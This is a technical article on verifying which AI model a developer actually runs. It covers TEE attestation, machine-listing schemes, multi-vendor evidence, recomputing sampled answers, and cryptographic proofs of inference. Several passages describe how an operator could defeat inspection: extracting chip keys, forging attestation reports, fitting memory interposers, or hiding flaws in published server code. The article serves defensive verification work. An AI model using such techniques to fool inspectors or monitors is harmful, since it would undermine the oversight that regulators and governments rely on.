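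NVIDIA promotes the second arrangement in a 2026 design that lets AI developers install secret models in buildings their customers control. The developers then have to worry about a customer with an interposer.

The third arrangement is the hardest, because the products were not designed for it. For AI developers with dedicated servers, NVIDIA recommends a set-up in which the owner of the building is untrusted, but the developer's own host software and administrators "remain trusted". This suits a developer who wants to protect weights from a cloud company, but a regulator checking the developer would be relying on the people under investigation. The regulator would have to require a stricter set-up, such as one that also protects the virtual machine from the developer's administrators.

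Even under a stricter set-up, the developer still has physical control of the hardware. It can buy a processor, extract its key over several weeks and practise on as many machines as it likes. It can then run an altered model at full speed on unprotected GPUs, and send inspectors a forged processor report together with genuine reports from a few GPUs reserved for this. Encrypting the weights doesn't stop the developer, because it already has them. It also writes or chooses the server program, so it could hide a flaw in the code it publishes for inspection.

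Attestation still catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model or mixing up audit results, which Schnabl and colleagues count among its benefits. It would also catch a developer that merely cut corners, so cheating would require deliberate fraud, and staff who knew about it might report it. But a government that suspects another government of hiding a dangerous model is worried about deliberate fraud, and a state would find it easier than a company to keep its staff quiet.

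Imamura accepts that nobody with a reason to cheat should have physical access to the machine, and recommends that a neutral party host it. Neutral hosting is manageable for an audit, which needs one server for a limited time. But a developer's everyday service may fill entire data centres, and moving all of it to a neutral host would be much harder.

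## Which defences reduce reliance on one chip or vendor?

If a verifier accepts a report from any genuine chip, an attacker needs to break only one chip and can choose the chip model that is easiest to attack. The easiest defence is to accept only machines that a trusted organisation has listed. Verifiers can also require better protection for each machine, ask for evidence from a second vendor, or check the AI model's answers without relying on a chip.

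### Accepting only known machines

The main TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm each give the processor a unique identifier, which appears in the vendor's certificate or in the attestation report. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, uses it to show which organisation manages a machine:

1. The organisation's administrator reads the machine's identifier from the vendor's certificate or a report, after checking the vendor's signature.
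2. The organisation signs a certificate of its own containing that identifier, and publishes it.
3. A verifier later checks an attestation report from the machine in the usual way.
4. The verifier also checks the organisation's certificate, and rejects the report if the two identifiers differ.

Step 4 added about 5 milliseconds to step 3 in tests with TDX and SGX reports. The organisation lists identifiers rather than attestation keys because the keys change with each security update. It can also revoke a machine without waiting for the vendor.

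To see why a key stolen elsewhere no longer works, let $L$ be the set of listed identifiers. The vendor's certificate ties the key $K_j$ of machine $j$ to its identifier:

$$\text{Sign}_V(K_j,\; j).$$

A thief with the private half of $K_j$ can sign any measurement, but the certificate identifies $j$, so the verifier rejects the report if $j$ is not in $L$. The verifier also rejects reports from an attacker who fits a DDRop board to their own server, because that server isn't listed.

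Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular SGX or TDX machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out the format. Individual endorsements have no revocation list, so they normally stay valid until they expire. Intel's tool sets the validity period to five years by default, although the draft advises shorter periods. Benny_Intel announced the first version of the tool on Intel's forum in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*.

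The draft also recommends an SGX factory reset when a machine changes hands, because buyers of second-hand servers cannot tell whether a previous owner extracted the key. The reset gives the machine a new identifier, so a key stolen earlier would match only the old endorsement.

AMD's equivalent is the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). Its certificate names a cloud company, so a verifier can require a particular company. However, *TEE Anchor* notes that the scheme is in principle only for cloud companies.

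*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence from a TPM. The cloud company certifies the TPM in each of its servers. When a server starts, Intel's measured-launch feature records the hypervisor and a virtual TPM program in the physical TPM's registers. The virtual TPM then creates an attestation key that it can use only while those registers hold the approved values. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of this key's public half in its TDX report, and the verifier checks that the TDX and TPM evidence match.

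DCEA provides evidence about the hypervisor as well as the owner, because with an ownership endorsement alone, a dishonest insider could run an altered hypervisor on a listed machine and use it for a software attack. The extra evidence is slower to produce. *TEE Anchor* cites signing times of about 550 milliseconds for the physical TPM and 300 for the virtual one. The prototype also works only with TDX, because SEV-SNP lacks the registers it needs.

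DCEA's security proof assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could probably get around DCEA by renting a genuine cloud server, collecting its TPM evidence and copying the hash of the TPM's key into a forged TDX report. To stop this, the verifier would also need to check the processor's identifier against a list.

All these schemes fail if the attacker owns a listed machine. The owner can extract that machine's key and use it to forge reports that carry an accepted identifier. With TEE Anchor, the owner also writes the list.

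Intel's format allows someone other than a machine's owner to sign an endorsement, so an outside inspectorate could endorse machines it had examined. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Its members vote on additions and may send someone to see the machine. But a registry entry shows only where a machine was when somebody checked, and an attacker could install a DDRop board in minutes afterwards.

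### Guarding the machine or moving it

The physical protection therefore has to continue after the inspection. One way is to use a neutral host, and Imamura considers cloud companies natural candidates. Their data centres are tightly controlled, and the locations are often secret.

Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company can be trusted not to tamper with its own servers because, if customers found out, the damage to its reputation and future revenue would far outweigh any gain. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary customer's data but weaker if the company has a stake in the result. Google, whose cloud the researchers used for their prototype, also develops the Gemini models, so a rival AI developer might not consider it neutral. Two governments checking an agreement would also have to consider which country's laws the cloud company must obey.

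Physical security alone does not stop Fabricked, which requires only control of the hypervisor and BIOS. A neutral host would therefore have to control the server's software as well as its hardware, and know where the machine had been before it arrived.

If a developer can't move its servers, inspectors could seal them where they are. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify machines on a company's own premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of any intrusion. The verifier then relies on the seals and the people who check them. A state that wanted to cheat could put far more effort into defeating a seal than a thief would.

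### Restoring freshness to memory

Better memory encryption would help even against a cheating owner, because it would remove the weaknesses that WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop exploit. The ciphertext would have to change on every write, and the processor would have to detect old copies of data.

Intel's SGX processors for personal computers did both, using a tree of counters whose top stayed inside the chip. Applying the same design to a modern server would be expensive. One 64-byte line of memory held the counters for eight lines below it, so the tree took up

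$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \tfrac{1}{512} + \dots = \tfrac{1}{7}$$

as much space as the data. Authentication codes took up another eighth, for a total of about 27%. Protecting 512 GB this way would use about 137 GB of extra memory.

It would also slow the processor down, because checking one line of memory may require reading its authentication code and a line of counters from each level of the tree. With 128 MB of protected memory, four levels were stored outside the chip, so a check took at most five extra reads. With 512 GB, there would be eight such levels and up to nine extra reads. Caching the counters avoids most of these reads, but it helps less with programs that access scattered addresses. Researchers have proposed packing 64 or more small counters into each line, which would make the tree much smaller.

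Even a perfect repair would be available only in new processors. It would not stop attacks that leak data from inside the processor, such as Foreshadow, or protect a chip whose root secret an attacker already has.

### Requiring evidence from several vendors

A verifier could depend less on any one design by requiring chips from different vendors to agree. For example, an operator could run the same model on an Intel server and an AMD server and have each sign its answer. The operator would then have to defeat both chips to pass off a false answer.

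Suppose the operator has a 10% chance of defeating each vendor's attestation during some period. If the failures are independent, the chance of defeating all $n$ vendors is

$$0.1^n.$$

Now suppose that half of each vendor's risk comes from a weakness they all share. There is then a 5% chance that everything fails together, and adding vendors cannot reduce it:

| Vendors that must agree | Chance of a forgery, independent failures | Chance of a forgery, 5% shared risk | Chance that at least one vendor's machine leaks the data, independent failures |
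|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27% |

The last column assumes the same 10% chance of a leak from each machine. Requiring more vendors makes it harder to pass off a false answer but easier to steal private data, because each machine that runs the model must hold the weights and the user's prompt. This defence is therefore better suited to verifying which model ran than to keeping a user's data secret.

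The 5% is only an illustration, but different vendors' chips do share weaknesses. Intel's and AMD's server processors both use deterministic memory encryption, and TEE.fail extracted secrets from both. One mistake in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code affected TPMs from several makers. TSMC manufactures chips for both AMD and NVIDIA, so one compromised factory could affect both. Buying from different countries may not give independent designs either. Hygon, a Chinese maker of server processors, based its first chips on a design licensed from AMD. An owner who cheats also has physical access to all the machines, whoever made them.

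The reports from different vendors must also support the same claim. A server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs already produces reports from two vendors, but TEE.fail defeated this setup because only the Intel report identifies the software that loaded the model.

### Open roots of trust

Outsiders have had to reverse-engineer much of what they know about Intel's and AMD's roots of trust. OpenTitan and Caliptra, by contrast, are projects that publish their designs. OpenTitan, which Google launched with partners in 2019, is a complete security chip with open hardware designs and firmware. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a smaller block that a manufacturer can build into a processor or GPU. Caliptra measures the firmware that the larger chip loads, and it holds the keys used to attest to that firmware.

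Open designs let independent researchers look for mistakes before manufacture. Anyone who read the design carefully could see that a lock on secret fuses was missing, as Shen and Qin found in AMD's Milan processors. Caliptra also derives attestation keys partly from a hash of the firmware, much as Buhren, Jacob and colleagues proposed for AMD, so altered firmware gets a different key.

Publishing a design doesn't ensure that anyone checks it carefully. The TPM reference code was public, yet every revision up to 2025 contained the two flaws disclosed in August 2026. If several vendors adopt Caliptra, a flaw in it could affect them all, which would weaken the case for requiring evidence from more than one vendor.

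An open design also cannot prove what is inside a particular chip. A factory could add a circuit or keep a copy of the secrets it programs, and a customer would have to destroy the chip to look for the circuit. Caliptra is one block within a larger chip, so the designs of the surrounding processor, its memory encryption and its power supply circuits can all remain secret. A correct Caliptra block could therefore sign an accurate measurement on a processor that leaks other data.

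### Reports that bring their own checking code

A verifier that accepts many kinds of chip needs code to check each kind's attestation reports. That code reads data that an attacker may have supplied, so a bug in the code for one rare chip could let the attacker take over the whole verifier. This is a reason to support only a few common kinds of chip.

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes "self-verifying evidence", in which the machine sends its attestation report with a reference to a small program that can check it. The verifier downloads the program, hashes it and runs it in a sandbox, which limits what a bug or malicious code can reach. The verifier's signed result includes the program's hash, so anyone relying on the result can decide whether to trust that program.

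Somebody must still approve each program in advance, usually on the word of the chip's vendor, because an attacker could otherwise supply a program that accepts every report. For SEV-SNP reports, the sandbox added less than 3 milliseconds when the verifier handled the cryptography outside it.

TrustMee makes it easier to accept chips from smaller vendors and makes a bug in one vendor's checking code less likely to affect the others. It doesn't protect against a compromised chip. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that the hardware never signs a false measurement, and an approved program will accept a report signed with a stolen key.

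### Recomputing a sample of answers

A verifier who has the model's weights doesn't need to trust the operator's chips. The operator first records a hash of every request and answer, so that it cannot change them later unnoticed. The verifier then picks some requests at random and reruns them on its own computer to check the answers.

If a fraction $f$ of the answers came from an altered model, the chance that a sample of $k$ includes at least one of them is

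$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

If the operator alters 1% of answers ($f = 1\%$), a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer, whether the service has produced 10,000 answers or 10 billion. If the operator alters only one answer in a million, the verifier needs to check about three million for the same chance.

Comparing the answers is also hard because GPUs round numbers as they calculate. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that the result can therefore change with the software, the number of requests processed together and the order of the additions. If this changes one word of an answer, the rest of the answer can change too. Verifiers can allow for small numerical differences, but an operator may be able to hide small changes within that allowance.

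To recompute an output, the verifier also needs the private requests, any hidden instructions and the random numbers used to choose words. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that a customer of a closed AI service has none of these. Recomputation is more practical for an inspector with legal access or a data centre that both sides trust.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference lets an operator show a verifier that a model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value like a hash that binds the operator to those exact weights. The operator then writes the model's calculation as a long list of equations over whole numbers and proves that they all hold.

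A simplified version shows how a short check can cover billions of equations. Write each equation as $c_i = 0$. After the operator has committed to every value in the calculation, the verifier picks a random number $\rho$ from a finite set of numbers $F$ and asks the operator to prove that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \rho^i = 0.$$

If at least one $c_i$ is nonzero, the sum is a nonzero polynomial in $\rho$ and equals zero for at most $N$ values of $\rho$. The chance that cheating goes undetected is therefore at most $N/|F|$, which is tiny if $F$ is large enough. In practice, the operator can derive $\rho$ from a hash of its commitments, so no live exchange is needed.

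These proofs do not depend on a secret in a chip, and anyone can check them years later without a vendor's certificate service. Their main drawback is the cost. Two systems from late 2026 handle fairly large models:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Proving speed | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
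| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times |
| Size of one proof | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Checks the random choice of words | Yes | No |

The figures for Sable and most of those for FlashProve come from Solberg, who built Sable. Song reports the range of 71 to 93 times for FlashProve, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a similar one. Sable's figure looks lower partly because Solberg compared it with his own, slower software for running the model. Compared with a faster production system, the figure is about 90 times.

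At public GPU prices, a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. An operator could prove only a random sample of its answers, chosen after it had committed to all of them. Proving one request in a thousand at 90 times the normal cost would add about 9% to the computing bill.

Both systems also prove the computation of a modified model, because they replace ordinary GPU arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which can change the output. The most likely next token in Sable's version matched that of the original Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3% of positions. For the proof to cover the calculation behind customers' answers, an operator would have to serve them the modified model.

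Sable is unsuitable for secret models, because about 20,000 proofs could reveal the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, and the system cannot detect when the operator cuts an answer short. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which introduced FlashProve, lists checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use.

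### Cheaper, partial proofs

Some researchers reduce the computation needed by proving only random parts of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to the whole calculation, then reveals the values along selected paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the full calculation, took 388 seconds. But the partial proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, partly because it must include some of the weights. It can also miss changes outside the selected paths.

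Song applies a similar idea to ordinary GPU arithmetic, so the operator can keep its existing software. The proof checks random blocks of the calculation and allows for normal rounding. If at least half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is at most $2^{-105}$. A cheat could try again with slightly different commitments, but even $2^{64}$ attempts would succeed with a probability of at most

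$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}.$$

However, this default setting tolerates errors in just under half of the work or the generated tokens. It can catch a company that secretly switches to a much cheaper model, but not one that changes a few important words. Lowering the limit to 10% would require 691 checks instead of 105, and a proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

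Even a full proof covers only the answers the operator submits for checking, so it can't show that no other model is running. It also doesn't hide a user's prompt from the operator, whose computers must process the prompt to answer it, so a service that promises privacy would still need a TEE.
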